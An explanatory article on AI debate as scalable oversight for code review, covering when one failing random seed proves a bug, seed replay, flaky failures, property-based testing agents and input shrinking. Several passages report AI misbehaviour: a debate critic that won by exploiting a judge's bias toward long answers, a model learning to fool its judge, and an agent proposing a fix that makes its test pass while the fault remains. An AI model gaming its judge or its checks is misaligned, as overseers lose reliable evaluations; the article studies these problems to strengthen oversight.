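# Seed search in AI code-review debates: when one failing seed proves a bug and when it is cherry-picking

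## Code-review debates, random seeds and the claims a failing run can support

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks how people can reward the right behaviour in a superhuman system when they often cannot judge efficiently whether its behaviour was desirable.

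In a code-review debate, a critic argues that a program is faulty and a defender argues that it is correct. The judge may run some of the code before deciding.

Many programs and tests make random choices. A critic can run such code thousands of times, each with a different seed (the number that fixes those choices), and show the judge only the run that failed. That run may be conclusive or badly misleading, depending on what the critic is trying to prove.

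### Evidence that a weak judge can run

Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and names the winner. The method assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They compare it to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell a strong move from a weak one but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. In a dispute about code, running the program can serve the same purpose as counting the score, because a judge who cannot follow the reasoning behind a bug report can still see that the program crashed.

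Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the material a debater reveals cannot itself be a lie. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever shows the coin. A run that the judge can repeat meets this condition, unlike a critic's report of having once seen a crash.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) built the same idea into a research programme at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. Debaters must back factual claims with evidence, which can include code that the judge runs to check its output. A judge who has not seen fully satisfactory evidence should stay at 50-50, even if one debater made a much better case.

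*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much runnable evidence helps weaker models review patches from stronger coding agents. It distinguished testimony, the agent's own account of its work, from grounded evidence, which is backed by a check that the review process itself ran. In one set, nine patches left out required behaviour, and a small reviewer that saw only the patches accepted all nine. When the reviewers also saw the results of the official tests, five of the six caught more defects and wrongly rejected fewer good patches than they had with organised but unchecked evidence. Two of them classified all 122 held-out cases correctly, and the larger models were not consistently better reviewers.

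Official tests are rarely available in practice, though, and Guo and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound. With static checks and automatically generated tests instead, the process caught 76% of defects in the main agent's patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. A decisive check makes a weak reviewer strong, but such checks are hard to find, and in a debate the critic has to look for them.

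The critic has one advantage in a code-review debate, because showing that a change is wrong usually takes a specific suspicion and a few checks, while writing a correct change takes a broad search. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) observed this difference with OpenAI's automated code reviewer. Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and letting it run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

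A good critic doesn't help a judge who won't check its objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired strong debaters with weaker judges and found that adding a critic helped in three of five pairings. On competitive-programming problems, it helped in only one of three. In that pairing, the critic gave the judge something concrete to test, such as an input on which the program went wrong. In one of the pairings that gained nothing, judges often took the critic's objection on trust and summarised it. They worked through the problem themselves in 67–82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

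Results outside code are also mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates about scientific and technological developments raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with no comparable gain for weaker AI judges in most settings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model trained on mathematics problems under a weaker AI judge. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers, and the model learned to fool the judge more slowly. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. Training that rewards winning would also reward a critic for showing an unrepresentative failing run, if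 the judge accepts it.

### "Works 100% of the time"

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a set of conference slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives a short sample debate that depends on this kind of evidence. One debater claims it can reverse the one-way hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which is easy to compute but supposedly infeasible to undo, using a made-up method called "centriphylation". The other debater replies that centriphylation will "fail 5% of the time" and that the attack needs thousands of runs, so its chance of success is close to zero.

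If each run independently has a 5% chance of failing, the probability that a thousand runs all succeed is 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10^−23. But a judge who has never heard of centriphylation cannot check the 5% figure.

Then the first debater overreaches and claims that the algorithm "works 100% of the time". The sceptic immediately drops the percentage and instead claims that the algorithm will either fail to run in an hour or fail on at least one of the 256-bit inputs in an attached file, inputs.txt. The first debater attaches the code, but it does not work, so the sceptic wins.

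Nobody in this exchange established the 5%, and the sceptic did not need to, because a single failure refutes a claim of 100%. The judge does not need any cryptography either, because a supposed reversal can be tested by running the answer through the hash function and comparing the result with the original hash. If the claim had been "works 95% of the time", one failure on an input the sceptic chose would have been compatible with it, and the file would have settled very little.

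The file also works only if the code always does the same thing on a given input. If centriphylation made random choices, the judge might run it on the input that failed for the sceptic and see it succeed. To make the failure reproducible, the file would have to list a seed with each input.

### What a seed fixes

An ordinary program calculates random numbers using an algorithm called a pseudo-random generator, whose output looks statistically random. The University of Vermont's *Using the seed* (2025), a page from a programming textbook, explains that the algorithm needs a starting point, called the seed. The generator then produces a sequence of numbers, one per request, and the same seed gives the same sequence.

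The documentation for Python's *random* module describes its generator, the Mersenne Twister, as "completely deterministic". If no seed is supplied, Python takes one from the operating system's source of randomness or from the clock, so an unseeded program behaves differently from run to run. With a seed of 42, the first number is always 0.6394 (to four places), and with 123 it is always 0.0524.

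A program that draws all its randomness from one seeded generator is a deterministic program with the seed as an extra input. However, Python's random module guarantees a repeatable sequence only if multiple threads are not running at once, and most of its algorithms may change between Python versions. For the basic function random(), which returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1, later versions will still be able to reproduce the old sequence from the old seed. Python also has a generator that takes its numbers from the operating system. Seeding has no effect on it, so a failure that depends on it has no seed for the critic to report.

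The small function below should return a random item from any non-empty list, but it has a fault.

```python
import random

def pick(items, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    return items[round(rng.random() * len(items))]
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so a list of n items has positions 0 to n − 1. The function pick chooses a position by multiplying a random number between 0 and 1 by n and rounding to the nearest whole number. Sometimes the result is n, a position that does not exist, and the program crashes. On a one-item list, seed 42 gives 0.6394, which rounds to 1 and causes the crash. Seed 123 gives 0.0524, which rounds to 0, and pick correctly returns the only item.

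A seed fails only in combination with an input. Seed 42, for example, causes no failure on a list of ten items, where it gives 6.394, which rounds to 6.

### Three claims

Here x is the input and s is the seed. F(x, s) is 1 if the program fails on input x with seed s, and 0 otherwise. A program fails when it violates a stated property, a condition that it should satisfy on every permitted run. For pick, the property is that it returns an item from the list.

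F is deterministic, and the randomness comes from drawing s. The failure rate p is the probability that F(x, s) = 1 when s is drawn at random. We write p(x) where the input matters. For pick on a list of n items, the crash happens when the random number falls in the top 1/(2n) of its range, so p = 1/(2n), which is 50% for one item, 5% for ten and 0.05% for a thousand.

A critic who reports that the program fails could mean any of three things. In the table, ∃ means "there is some", Pr means probability, and t is a threshold the debaters agree on, such as 5%.

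| Claim | In symbols | In words | What the critic may search over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | ∃x ∃s: F(x, s) = 1 | Some permitted input and seed make the program fail | Inputs and seeds |
| Mixed claim | ∃x: Pr over s [F(x, s) = 1] ≥ t | On some permitted input, the program fails at rate t or more over random seeds | Inputs only |
| Rate claim | Pr over x and s [F(x, s) = 1] ≥ t | With input and seed both drawn at random, the program fails at rate t or more | Neither |

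The last column follows from one rule. The critic may search freely over anything introduced by the word "some" in the claim, but not over anything described there as a random draw.

To support the existence claim, the critic gives the judge a one-item list and the seed 42, and the judge runs pick once and sees it crash. It doesn't matter whether the critic found that seed on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. Showing that seed 123 works doesn't help the defender, who claims that every permitted input and seed works. The defender can still dispute whether the input and seed are permitted. An empty list crashes pick on every seed, but the stated property covers only lists with at least one item, so that crash does not violate it. Likewise, if a program always ships with one built-in seed, a crash on another seed is no evidence against it.

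Now suppose the critic makes the mixed claim that there is a list on which pick crashes at least 40% of the time. The critic may try as many lists as it likes, and should, since a one-item list fails far more often than a long one. But seed 42 no longer counts for more than any other seed, and the judge must test the claim on fresh seeds that the critic did not choose. A hundred of these should produce about fifty crashes on the one-item list and most likely none on a list of a thousand items. A critic who ran ten thousand seeds on the longer list could still expect to find about five failures, and could show the judge any one of them.

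A rate claim also requires an agreed account of where the inputs come from. If lists of every length from 1 to 100 are equally likely, pick crashes on about 2.6% of calls. If the program only ever sees lists of a thousand items, the figure is 0.05%. A critic who tests one-item lists with fresh seeds and reports a 50% failure rate has made a valid measurement, but it supports the mixed claim, not the rate claim. The same restriction applies to the defender. Twenty successful runs are little evidence of a low failure rate if the defender ran two hundred and selected those twenty.

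Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check, has long distinguished the existence claim from the mixed claim. In the classification Irving and colleagues use, a single persuader corresponds to a formula of the form "there is some x that the judge, on checking, accepts". The existence claim has that form, with the failing input and seed together as x. The paper behind the slides (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also defines a class of problems in which the check involves chance. If the answer is yes, some piece of evidence must pass the check with probability above 2/3, and if it is no, every piece of evidence must pass with probability below 1/3.

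With a hundred runs, a judge in a code review can easily tell a program that fails 2/3 of the time from one that fails 1/3 of the time, but can't reliably tell a 5% failure rate from 4.9%. Debaters arguing over a mixed claim or a rate claim would therefore do better to pick rates far enough apart for the judge to distinguish with the runs available. An existence claim needs no such margin, because F(x, s) is either 1 or 0.

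The function pick has a second fault. Rounding gives the first item only half its fair share, so in a list of ten it comes up 5% of the time instead of 10%. No single seed can expose this fault, because the first item is always a permitted result. To prove it, a critic has to count results over many random seeds. Replacing round with int, which drops the fraction, fixes both faults.

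## Existence claims: why one failing seed is enough

A single crash refutes the claim that pick works on every permitted list and seed. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a set of conditions H and a proposition P. The claim is true if every input that meets H makes P true. A counterexample is an input that meets H but makes P false. For pick, an input is a list and a seed together.

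The length of the critic's search doesn't affect whether a failing seed proves a bug. If a program fails at rate p on some input, a critic who tries N random seeds finds at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For `pick` on a thousand-item list, where p is 0.05%, ten thousand seeds give a 99.3% chance of a crash. A long enough search will almost certainly find a failure whenever p is above zero, so finding one is poor evidence of how large p is. But a correct program has p = 0, so the probability of finding a failure is 0 for every N. Once the judge repeats the failing run, the critic has proved that the bug exists, even if it hid thousands of successful runs.

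### What the judge still has to settle

A crash or a wrong-looking output proves that the program is faulty only if:

- the specification permits the input and the seed;
- the code really promises the property that failed;
- a correct program could never violate that property, even by bad luck;
- the failure recurs when the judge runs the same code on the same input and seed.

A judge can usually replay a failure if the code version, input and seed are recorded. Whether that failure is a bug depends on what the code is for, which the judge can't learn just by running it.

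The same questions come up in property-based testing. A programmer writes down a property, such as "sorting a list never changes its length", and a testing library generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that does this for Python code. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and used Hypothesis, a testing library that also simplifies any failing input it finds. The agent reads the documentation and source code, proposes its own properties, writes and runs the tests, and decides whether each failure is a real bug.

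The agent's instructions cover most of the conditions above. The agent must write a short script that reproduces the failure and check that the same input fails consistently. A crash on unvalidated input counts as a false alarm if every caller of the function validates the input first. A failure of a mathematical property also counts as a false alarm if the agent assumed the property without any claim in the code to support it.

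The instructions do not include a check for whether a correct program could fail the test, and in one case it could. The function item_hash, part of a plugin for Amazon's CloudFormation service, computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The agent tested whether two different lists always get different fingerprints, which even a correct function can't guarantee because different lists can share a short fingerprint. It found that all lists got the same one. This was a real bug, caused by a mistake in the line that sorts a list. That line discarded the list's contents, so the function computed the fingerprint of an empty value.

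But the property was too strong. Fingerprints have a fixed length, so some pairs of inputs must share one. The agent's own repair also sorts the items before combining them, as the original code was trying to do, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] would still get the same fingerprint. A critic could go on producing such pairs against the repaired code for ever. Much better evidence is that [1, 2, 3], ["a", "b", "c"] and the empty list all have the same fingerprint, which no sensible design would allow. (Tests of averages have a similar weakness, because correct random code fails them now and then.)

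### A distribution with no negative values

The `random.wald` function in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. This distribution describes, for example, how long a particle with a steady drift and random jitter takes to reach a fixed distance. That time is always positive. The function takes a mean and a scale, and its documentation requires both to be greater than zero.

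In Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, a transcript of a run from September 2025, the agent tested whether every sample is greater than zero. Hypothesis found a violation at a mean of 265150.0 and a scale of 0.00390625. The agent then set the seed to 0 and printed ten samples with those settings. The first and third were exactly 0.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, traced the fault to catastrophic cancellation. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 significant digits. When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, most of those digits cancel, and the rest may be mostly rounding error.

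A standard method for drawing Wald samples shows how this produces a zero. Write μ for the mean and λ for the scale. The method draws a normally distributed random number z, sets Y = μz², and computes

x = μ + (μ / 2λ) × (Y − √(Y² + 4λY))

Suppose z is 2, with the agent's values for μ and λ. Then Y is 1,060,600. The exact square root is about 3 × 10^−11 below 1,060,600.0078125, but the computer can store numbers of that size only in steps of about 2 × 10^−10, so it stores 1,060,600.0078125. The bracket comes to −0.0078125. Multiplying by μ/2λ, which is 33,939,200, gives −265,150, and adding μ gives exactly 0. The correct answer is about 0.00098. (A last step, which sometimes replaces x with μ²/x, leaves a zero as it is.)

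The positive samples also lose precision. Two of the ten samples the agent printed, 0.00395104 and 0.01975521, are two and ten times 0.00197552, because the formula can produce only certain widely spaced values. Seed 0 is typical in producing a zero. The formula gives a zero for most values of z beyond about 1.4 in either direction, so more than half of all seeds would produce at least one zero in ten samples.

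The agent got the repair wrong. It proposed replacing any zero or negative result with a positive number, about 2 × 10^−308. The function would then pass the agent's test while returning an answer about 300 orders of magnitude too small. A failing run can prove that a fault exists without identifying its cause, and a patch that stops the failure may leave the fault in place.

A proper repair must avoid the subtraction. For example, x = 4λμY / (Y + √(Y² + 4λY))² is algebraically the same formula, but it only adds, multiplies and divides positive numbers, and for z = 2 it gives 0.00098. The patch by Maaz and colleagues also reformulated the calculation, and NumPy's maintainers found that this lowered the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The patch, whose title refers to negative samples, was included in NumPy 2.3.4.

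Four weeks before the run with the zeros, the agent had reported negative samples. In that report, which Maaz and colleagues reprint, the mean is 100 million, the scale is 1, and the script draws a thousand samples with seed 42. Rounding in the formula above can make a sample negative. For z near 2, the correct value is about 0.25, but the formula can only produce values about 3 apart, so a rounding error in the wrong direction can give roughly −3.

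A defender has no good answer to a negative sample from a Wald distribution. The distribution gives negative numbers zero probability, and rounding a positive number to the nearest value the computer can store never makes it negative. The judge only needs to know that Wald samples can't be negative and check for a minus sign.

The defender has more arguments when the sample is zero, and one of them concerns the specification. Older documentation for SciPy, a related scientific library, gives the distribution's formula for x > 0, while a later page gives it for x ≥ 0. NumPy's documentation says the function draws samples from the distribution but doesn't mention zero. The difference hardly matters in exact mathematics, where the probability of drawing exactly zero is nil, but both sides can cite it in the debate.

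The defender can also point out that, because of rounding, even a perfectly accurate program would sometimes break the rule that every sample is greater than zero. NumPy permits any scale above zero, including the smallest positive number the computer can store, about 5 × 10^−324. With that scale and z = 2, the correct sample is about a quarter of the scale, which rounds to 0.

In the seed-0 case the critic should still win, because the correct values are around a thousandth, which the computer can store without difficulty. But the judge has to follow an argument about numerical precision or run a more accurate implementation for comparison. A critic who has both failures should show the negative one, because it violates a weaker guarantee, and it is harder to deny that the code was meant to provide that.

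One fix the agent suggested in its August report was to replace negative samples with 0, which would have made an indisputable failure open to dispute.

### Failures that reproduce but may not be bugs

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, some chosen by hand and the rest sampled at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It wrote 984 bug reports covering 786 of the modules, at $5.56 per report.

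To estimate how many reports were valid, the researchers had Claude score them all, then drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two researchers assessed each report independently, then discussed their disagreements. They accepted 56% as valid bugs and thought 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. With only 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% figure is 42% to 70%. The sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 reports was probably lower.

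The agent had instructions to report only failures it could reproduce. If it followed them, a judge who accepted every reproducible failure would have been wrong on 44% of the sample.

The two researchers also often disagreed before they talked. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They had the code, the failing input and an explanation, but they point out that validating bugs across so many libraries takes expertise in each one. A weaker judge would presumably do no better without help.

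Ranking the reports helped a lot. After the first review, the researchers wrote a stricter scoring guide and had Claude apply it to all the reports. Of the 21 that got full marks, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting.

Many disputes depend on what the programmer intended. The Python library requests, which programs use to fetch web pages, has a class called LookupDict. Its name and code suggest that it is a kind of dict, Python's standard table of keys and values. The agent's test showed that it doesn't behave like one. Someone had raised the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that LookupDict was never meant to behave like a dict.

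The dateutil library has a function that calculates the date of Easter by any of three methods. The agent tested whether the result was always a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, one method returned 19 April, which Python gives as a Friday, and another returned 5 May. The agent reported both as errors.

The two answers are the same day. The first method uses the Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the Gregorian calendar in 2480, so 19 April Julian is 5 May Gregorian. That day is a Sunday, and Orthodox Easter can fall in May. The Friday appeared because Python treated a Julian date as a Gregorian one. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed it was confusing. Replaying the failure would not have revealed any of this, because the function returns the same dates every time.

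The printed test for Easter has a separate flaw, which a judge could have caught. It discards every exception, including the ones Python raises when a check fails, so it can't fail on any year. Only the short script that accompanies it shows the disputed dates. Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which the agent noticed the same mistake in one of its own tests, corrected it and then found a real bug.

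Other failures are clearly bugs. A function in an Amazon toolkit, slice_dictionary, should split a table into smaller pieces, but it returned the first piece repeatedly, so a table with two entries came back as two copies of the first. No user would want a function to lose data this way, and the maintainers merged a patch.

Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide the right property to test. They also became more cautious about filing reports. In a later round, they sent high-priority bugs to three expert reviewers and dropped any bug that even one reviewer was unsure about. Running the failing script takes seconds, but the reviewers spent an average of an hour on each bug.

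The maintainers may not be available during a code-review debate, so the critic's safest course is to choose a property that the documentation states outright and quote it alongside the failing run. It would be better still for both sides to agree on the property before the search starts, so that the defender can't claim a different intention after seeing the crash. Whether a bug exists is a separate question from whether it is common or serious enough to matter.

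### Searching for the failing input

A critic who only runs more seeds may never find a failure that exists. When a test generates random inputs, its seed determines which inputs it tries. Suppose one random input in 100,000 triggers a bug, and each run of the test tries 200 inputs. A single run then has a 0.2% chance of finding the bug. For a 95% chance, the critic needs about 300,000 inputs, or 1,500 runs with different seeds. Searching that many seeds is a legitimate way to support an existence claim, but it is a slow way to find a bug that might be obvious from reading the code.

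Sinha and colleagues collected incorrect solutions from Codeforces, a programming-competition site. In 21 of them, the programmer had planted code that gives a wrong answer only if one particular, unlikely number appears in the input. Random inputs would hardly ever contain that number, but anyone who reads the program can see which number to try.

They removed those submissions from their benchmark, along with 58 others that randomly generated tests could break within a minute. That left 324 incorrect solutions whose faults took some reasoning to expose. They gave each model the problem and the faulty code, and asked for a program that prints a valid input that makes the code fail. A script checked that the input met the problem's rules, and a correct solution supplied the right answer for comparison.

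In February 2025, AI critics were much worse at finding inputs that broke subtly wrong programs than at writing correct ones, even when they could run the code and see the results. The best models found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the wrong programs. The competition rating of one of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini, implied it could solve about 48% of the same problems from scratch.

More recent models do far better on a related task. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 problems, with 365 bugs planted across 40 Python libraries. Except for some of the easiest, the bugs are designed so that generic random inputs almost never trigger them. The model reads the library's documentation, works out how the code should behave, and writes a Hypothesis test that aims its random inputs at the cases most likely to violate that behavior.

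Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the bugs, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, and the weakest of the nine models found 42.1%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2025 result, because the programs, faults and instructions all differed. But they show that by 2026 a capable critic could find most failures of a kind that blind sampling would miss.

In 62% of the missed bugs that Jing and colleagues sampled, the model's generator covered the wrong range of values or the test filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug. One of the hardest bugs appears only when a file in TOML, a configuration format, splits one table into three or more interleaved sections. No model found it in more than one of its first three runs with the same prompt. A critic that finds no failing input may have searched the wrong inputs, so its failure is weak evidence that the program is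 correct.

A critic making an existence claim needs to find only one bug in a program, and by that measure the models look even stronger. When Jing and colleagues simply asked Opus 4.8 to write a test that fails, it usually stopped after the first bug it found. It found only 39% of all the bugs, but it found at least one bug in 96.5% of the problems, which would usually be enough to win a debate. However, the programs in the benchmark averaged between three and four bugs each, and a program with a single bug would give the critic only one target.

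In the benchmark, Jing and colleagues credited a test only if it failed on the faulty library and passed once they had removed the bug. This rule caught bad tests, which matters because models often get the property wrong. Among the misses they sampled from the simpler prompt, 59% involved a test whose expected answer was incorrect. A judge in a code-review debate has no repaired copy to run, and has to catch that kind of mistake from the specification or the defender's objections.

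## Replaying and shrinking a failing run

After a critic finds a failing run, the judge must be able to repeat and understand it. Repeating it, which programmers call replay, means running the same code on the same input with the same seed. Understanding the failure can be harder, because random tests tend to fail first on large, cluttered inputs. Testing libraries therefore shrink a failing input by automatically searching for a simpler one that still fails.

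Replaying and shrinking a failing run can both mislead a judge. A real failure may not recur on replay, and shrinking may replace the bug the critic reported with a different one.

### What a seed leaves open

A test of a randomized program can involve two seeds. The testing library uses one to choose inputs, and the program uses the other for its own random choices. If Hypothesis finds a list and a seed that crash `pick`, the judge can call `pick` with them and ignore Hypothesis's own seed.

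Neither seed controls everything that can affect a run. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, a fixed seed produces the same test inputs only if nothing else varies, including timing, hash randomisation and external state.

Hash randomisation affects the order of items in a set. Python arranges a set using a number computed from each item, and for text it changes that computation every time it starts. Suppose a program turns a set of three names into a list and calls `pick` with seed 123. It always gets the first name, but which name comes first can change from run to run. (Setting the environment variable PYTHONHASHSEED to a fixed number stops this.)

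Timing can affect the result when a program does several things at once. If two threads draw from the same generator, whichever runs first gets the next number. Leftover state from an earlier run, such as a file or database entry, can also change the result.

A seed may also fail to reproduce a run if software versions have changed. QuickCheck, the Haskell library that popularised property-based testing, doesn't support replaying a seed saved by a different version. *Reproducing failures*, an older page of Hypothesis' documentation, says that a new version of Python, or of anything else involved, might change how a test behaves.

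### Failures that do not recur

When an input makes a test fail, the Hypothesis library runs the test on that input again. If the test now passes, Hypothesis raises a FlakyFailure error with the original error attached.

Hypothesis' *Flaky failures* describes a test that fails the first time it is called and passes every time after that, whatever the input. When Hypothesis runs the test with the number 0, it fails. When Hypothesis runs it with 0 again, it passes.

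A related error, FlakyStrategyDefinition, covers cases where the code that generates the inputs is unreliable. For example, a generator might store every number it has produced and skip those numbers later, so the same random choices would give a different input the second time.

Hypothesis doesn't require a test to be fully deterministic. A test may use threads or random numbers as long as they don't affect which inputs it draws or whether it passes.

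A flaky failure can come from the program, the test or the environment, and finding the cause can take days. Amateur Hour's *A Debugging Story* (2023) describes a case at a division of Facebook, where a test of neural-network code failed in an estimated 5–10% of runs. Hypothesis printed a seed that was supposed to reproduce the failure, but it didn't. The engineer then ran the test 10,000 times, on a laptop and on the company's test server, and it never failed.

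The engineer finally reproduced the failure by running the whole test file 10,000 times. Two sets of tests had inherited the same test from a shared template, and Hypothesis saved their inputs under the same key in its database, so they interfered with each other. Setting a seed by hand had switched that database off, which removed the cause. The engineer spent 30 to 40 hours on the problem.

If this test had come up in a debate, either side could have misled the judge. The defender could have replayed the printed seed, shown the test passing and accused the critic of inventing the failure. The critic could have blamed the neural network, which was working correctly.

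If nobody can replay a failure that the critic saw once, the judge has only the critic's word for it and, under Bowman's rule, should stay at 50-50. A passing replay doesn't prove the program correct either. If a failure recurs on 5% of runs, a single replay will probably pass, while 59 replays have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once. More replays help only if they include whatever causes the failure, which the engineer's first 10,000 did not.

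### What to hand the judge

Hypothesis can save a failure in several ways, which preserve different information about it. The table is based on the API reference and Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests*.

| Tool | What it preserves | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Example database | Failing inputs, which Hypothesis saves automatically and tries first next time | An upgrade of Hypothesis or an edit to the test may invalidate the saved inputs |
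| `@seed` | The series of inputs that the test tries | Timing, hash randomisation or outside state can change the result |
| `@reproduce_failure` | A coded record of one failing input | It works only in the version of Hypothesis that produced it |
| `@example` | The input itself, written into the test | Hypothesis runs it as written and doesn't shrink it |

For a debate, `@example` is usually the best choice. The judge can read the input and check whether the specification permits it, which is impossible with a coded record. The input also stays the same when the library changes. If the code under test uses randomness, the critic must also supply the program's seed.

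To make a replay possible, the critic should hand over:

- the exact version of the code, and the test that checks the property;
- the input, written out in full, and the program's seed;
- the versions of the language and libraries;
- the command to run, with any environment settings;
- any files or database entries that must exist beforehand.

For `pick`, almost all of this fits in one line, `pick(["a"], 42)`. For a more complicated program, the critic should replay the failure in a fresh process, preferably on a clean machine, before showing it to the judge. If the failure recurs only on the critic's machine, something is missing from the list.

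### Bringing timing under the seed's control

Some of the worst bugs depend on the order of events, which an ordinary seed doesn't control. Deterministic simulation testing solves this by replacing the clock, the network and other unpredictable parts with simulated versions, and using one source of random data to decide every delay and fault. The timing becomes part of s in F(x, s), so testers can replay a failure that depends on it like any other.

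In *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST*, Wickström (2025) used this method on Amp, an AI coding agent from Sourcegraph. Users had reported corrupted conversations and an agent that seemed to spin forever. Reproducing such problems by hand was usually impractical or impossible.

Wickström's test simulates a user who sends messages, cancels, resumes and waits. It also simulates the replies from the AI model and from the tools that Amp calls, with random delays and errors. The clock is fake, so the test can skip to the end of every pending delay. It then checks that the agent is idle and its data is intact. If a run fails, the test gives a command that reruns it exactly.

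Wickström found several bugs in about a week of work, and the test exposed most of them within a second. In one, Amp started some tool calls while others were still arriving from the model. The results could end up split across the wrong messages, and the model's provider then rejected every further request in that conversation. Another bug, which took about a minute to find, left a tool call running after the user had cancelled it. Wickström could reproduce this bug perfectly but had not yet found its cause.

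A defender can still object that the simulation allows something that never happens in reality. A substitute for the model, for example, might send replies in an order the real model never uses. The best answer is to reproduce the failure outside the simulation. Wickström did this for a bug in which Amp's helper agents never reported that they had finished. The real program showed a progress spinner that never stopped, in both the code editor and the command-line version.

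### Shrinking a list by hand

A failure that replays perfectly may still be hard to understand. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) includes a random search tree with 31 nodes that breaks a faulty program, although only one of those nodes is needed to break it.

QuickCheck simplifies such inputs by trial and error. A function called a shrinker takes the failing input and returns a list of simpler candidates. QuickCheck tests them in order and runs the shrinker again on the first one that still fails. It never goes back to a candidate it has passed over, and it stops when no candidate fails.

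The function below should sort a list, but it turns the list into a set first, which throws away repeated items.

```python
def bad_sort(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Sorting should never change a list's length. Suppose a random test finds that a sort function violates this property on the list [17, −4, 9, 250, 6, 9, 31, −88], which contains 9 twice. The shrinker first tries the empty list, then removes blocks of items, starting with half the list and moving to smaller blocks. Once it can't remove anything more, it lowers one number at a time.

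| Current failing list | Candidates that pass | First candidate that fails |
|---|---|---|
| [17, −4, 9, 250, 6, 9, 31, −88] | [ ], [6, 9, 31, −88], [17, −4, 9, 250] | [9, 250, 6, 9, 31, −88] |
| [9, 250, 6, 9, 31, −88] | [ ], [9, 31, −88], [9, 250, 6], [250, 6, 9, 31, −88] | [9, 6, 9, 31, −88] |
| [9, 6, 9, 31, −88] | [ ], [9, 31, −88], [9, 6, −88], [6, 9, 31, −88] | [9, 9, 31, −88] |
| [9, 9, 31, −88] | [ ], [31, −88] | [9, 9] |
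| [9, 9] | [ ], [9], and lists such as [0, 9] and [9, 5] | none |

After 17 tests the shrinker reaches [9, 9], and the bug is obvious. Removing either item makes the failure disappear. MacIver (2019), who created Hypothesis, calls such a result one-minimal, a term from an early shrinking method called delta debugging.

But [0, 0] is simpler than [9, 9] and also fails. The shrinker can't get there by changing one number at a time, because [0, 9] and [9, 0] both pass. It has reached a local minimum, where every small step makes the failure vanish even though a simpler failing input exists. A shrinker that could lower equal numbers together would reach [0, 0].

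A judge should therefore not assume that every detail of a shrunk input matters. Nothing about this bug requires a 9.

### Shrinking the random choices

The QuickCheck method may shrink a failing input to a forbidden one unless someone specifies which inputs are permitted, and this weakness matters more in a debate. For `pick`, the first candidate is the forbidden empty list. `pick` crashes on it, so the shrinker would accept it at once and lose the valid counterexample. A QuickCheck user can prevent this by adding the condition to the property, but the library may then waste many tests on candidates it has to discard.

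Hypothesis avoids the problem by shrinking the random choices that produced the input. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes a generator as a program that turns a sequence of choices into an input. Hypothesis records the sequence behind a failing input, edits it, and reruns the generator on the edited version. If the new input also fails, the library keeps it.

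It picks the shorter of two sequences. If they are the same length, it picks the one with the smaller value at the first place where they differ. Shorter sequences usually produce smaller inputs. For C programs generated by Csmith, the correlation between sequence length and program size was 0.73.

For example, suppose a list generator draws a 1 before each item and a 0 to stop. The list [9, 250, 9] comes from the sequence 1, 9, 1, 250, 1, 9, 0. Deleting the neighbouring choices 1 and 250 leaves 1, 9, 1, 9, 0, which gives [9, 9]. If the generator drew the length first, the sequence would be 3, 9, 250, 9, and removing 250 would also require changing the 3 to a 2. MacIver and Donaldson designed Hypothesis's list generator to make deletions easy.

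They also work through a program that crashes on lopsided trees. The generator draws a 1 for a branch, followed by its two subtrees, and a 0 for a leaf. The first failing tree takes 25 choices:

- 1101101100001101101001000
- 101101101001000, after collapsing the left half of the tree to a leaf
- 1011000, after collapsing another subtree to a leaf
- 1010100, after swapping two subtrees

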